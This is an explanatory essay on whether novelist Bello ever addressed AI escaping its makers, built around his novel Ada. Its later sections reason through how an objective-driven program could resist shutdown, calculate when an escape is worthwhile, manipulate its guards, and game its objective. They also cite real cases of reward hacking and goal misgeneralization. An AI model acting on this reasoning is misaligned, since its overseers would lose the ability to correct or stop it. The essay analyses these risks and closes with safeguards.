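No known interview includes Bello discussing whether an AI could escape its designers, or predicting when AI might act autonomously, choosing and carrying out its own actions without a person approving each one. If he ever did, it was most likely with French journalists when *Ada* came out, but none of those conversations has been found. The available material consists of a brief, undated mention of "threats" and a long 2023 conversation in which the subject never came up.

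### What Bello has said about danger

The brief mention is on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books and ask authors questions. Bello wrote that AI had always fascinated him. After finishing his previous book, he read some essays about the "threats and opportunities" of robots and machine learning, and knew he had found his next subject. Goodreads shows his answer without the question, but it looks like a reply to one of the site's ready-made questions, which asks authors where they got the idea for their most recent book. If so, the book is *Ada*, and Bello probably answered before his next novel, *L'homme qui s'envola*, appeared in 2017.

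Bello was explaining how he picked a subject, not making a forecast, and he didn't name the essays or the threats. Some writers at the time worried about losing control of AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014). Others worried about jobs, including Martin Ford, who warned of a jobless future in *Rise of the Robots* (2015). Bello's phrase about robots and machine learning fits Ford's concern at least as well as Bostrom's, and so does a program that does a novelist's work.

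Albertine's publicity for the January 2017 talk describes AI as having fascinated Bello "for over twenty years" and expresses no alarm. Danger is more prominent in the novel's marketing. The 2018 blurb on Apple Books mentions the "powers and dangers of technology". Bello published that edition, so he probably approved the phrase and may have written it, but the blurb was meant to sell a detective story. The British bookseller Blackwell's describes Ada as apparently "unstoppable", but the word comes at the end of a list that includes talking, joking and giving opinions, so it may only mean that Ada never stops talking.

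### The question about fear

When Gauthier interviewed Bello on *Remarquable* in early 2023, neither man mentioned an AI escaping or causing a catastrophe. Gauthier suggested that ChatGPT was stirring up a fear of machines one day overtaking people, which he called a real anguish for some, but he didn't ask whether Bello shared it. He moved on to Kasparov and to whether writers and machines might collaborate, and Bello talked about research and drafting in reply.

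Bello's silence is weak evidence that he was unworried, because he was answering a different question. Even the fear that Gauthier described wasn't quite about control, since a chess computer that can beat everyone in the world still only plays chess. The two men also very probably spoke before late March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Interviewers didn't yet routinely ask people who had written about AI whether it might end badly.

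Bello's silence about an AI escaping its designers is some evidence that the idea wasn't much on his mind that winter, because he had several chances to bring it up. He chose his own questions for the oracle, and the one about AI was about readers. He was willing to talk about other dangers, comparing the world's response to climate change to a liner that turns a millimetre at a time as it nears an iceberg. One of the historical landmarks he picked was a book by Isaac Asimov, but he chose *Foundation* (1951), in which a scholar uses statistics to predict the course of history, rather than *I, Robot* (1950), whose stories are about robots with built-in laws against harming people.

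He was also reluctant to make predictions, even about his own project, so he was unlikely to offer a date for autonomous AI. When Gauthier asked him to describe a future in which The Population Project had succeeded, Bello replied that he had no idea. He said there were 100,000 possible futures, and in most of them a register of everyone alive wouldn't change much.

### A disappearance in a detective story

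Bello had literary reasons to make somebody disappear, so the AI's escape from its makers in the novel may not reflect his opinion on whether a real one could escape. In *The Disappearance of Emilie Brunet* (2010), a detective investigates a woman's disappearance, and Albertine describes the book as a tribute to Agatha Christie and Edgar Allan Poe. Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue" is the model for locked-room mysteries, and Ada vanishes from a sealed room. In *L'homme qui s'envola*, a businessman fakes his own death and a detective hunts for him.

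Bello believed that novelists keep returning to the same obsessions. If so, disappearance looks like one of his, and the escape in *Ada* may come more from detective fiction than from any view about software. He could also have been worried about an AI escaping, but we can't tell from the plot.

### What Ada's objective could lead to

Bello came closest to the problem of control when talking about oil companies. On *Remarquable*, he acted out an argument in which somebody tells a company to stop producing oil. The company replies that finding oil is its job, that it knows little about new forms of energy, and that it won't simply close, because its shareholders have given it a mandate to make money from their capital. Bello's point was that everyone in the climate debate has reasons, and he didn't connect the example with AI. But the company resists closure without being told to, because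 it couldn't fulfil its mandate after closing.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. The argument applies well to Ada and its objective of 100,000 readers. Bello never told Gauthier how such an objective might lead to an escape, so the steps below are an inference from the objective, not his explanation or a summary of the novel.

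Whether Ada could escape its designers depends largely on what kind of program it is. It might write a romance when someone presses a button and then stop, in which case nothing else would be useful to it. Or it might compare the actions open to it, estimate how much each would improve its chance of success, and carry out the best one.

Such a program would do better if it knew which romances sell, and better still if it knew where readers lose interest, which e-readers can record. Its makers might be happy to supply sales figures but not the private reading habits of millions of people, a distinction that its objective doesn't include.

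It would also have a use for time. Imagine that each novel has a 5% chance of reaching 100,000 readers, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one of *n* novels succeeds is then:

1 − 0.95^n

That gives 51% after 14 novels and 90% after 45. The real figures would be lower, since the public might reject all of Ada's novels for the same reason. Still, if the company planned to shut Ada down after one failure, preventing the shutdown would greatly improve Ada's chance of success, and a program could work this out without fearing death.

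Leaving the laboratory is a harder case. If a failed attempt would end the project, Ada should try to leave only when:

chance of getting out × chance of success outside > chance of success inside

If Ada had a 30% chance of success inside and 50% outside, it would need a better than 60% chance of getting out to make an escape attempt worthwhile. But its chances may not be better outside. The Turing Corporation also wants 100,000 readers, and it has money, lawyers and presumably contacts in publishing, which a fugitive program would lack. So the objective alone doesn't explain the escape. Ada gains by leaving only if its makers hinder that goal, for example because they restrict its data or intend to replace it. Locking Ada in a sealed room might therefore give it a reason to leave.

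Influence over people would help an AI escape its designers. A program that understands emotions well enough to write a love story could use the same skill to influence an employee with a key, or the detective looking for it. In 2002 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this idea by playing an imprisoned AI in text conversations, and twice persuaded the person acting as its guard to let it out. He kept the transcripts secret, so others can't judge how he did it, and the guards faced no danger from a real AI.

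Bello gave Ada's objective first in terms of readers and then in terms of copies, and either wording causes problems even if Ada never escapes. A program that had to sell copies could buy them itself, if it had the money. One that had to reach readers could give the book away, and the company would earn nothing. A target of "at least 100,000" also doesn't guarantee that Ada would stop there. Bostrom pointed out that a machine told to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had finished, so it might keep checking and making more to be safe.

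When *Ada* was published, programs were already following their objectives to the letter. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

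None of this explains why Ada wants a Pulitzer. The prize would sell books, but a romance writer who needs 100,000 readers has much easier ways to find them, so the ambition looks more like a new objective than a means to the old one. Programs can pick up unintended objectives in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin always placed at the far right of a game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. If Ada had learned from readers' praise, it might have come to seek praise, with sales as a by-product.

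A program able to write a good novel would probably understand what its makers meant, but this helps only if its training also made it act on that understanding. Companies now train language models on instructions and on people's judgements of the answers, instead of giving them one number to increase, and the models usually interpret requests sensibly. A current model is therefore less likely than a program built like Ada to make the mistake of buying 100,000 copies of its own book. The makers could also set a deadline, cap the program's spending and require a person to approve its plans. Those limits would block most of the steps above, as long as Ada couldn't persuade the person to approve them.
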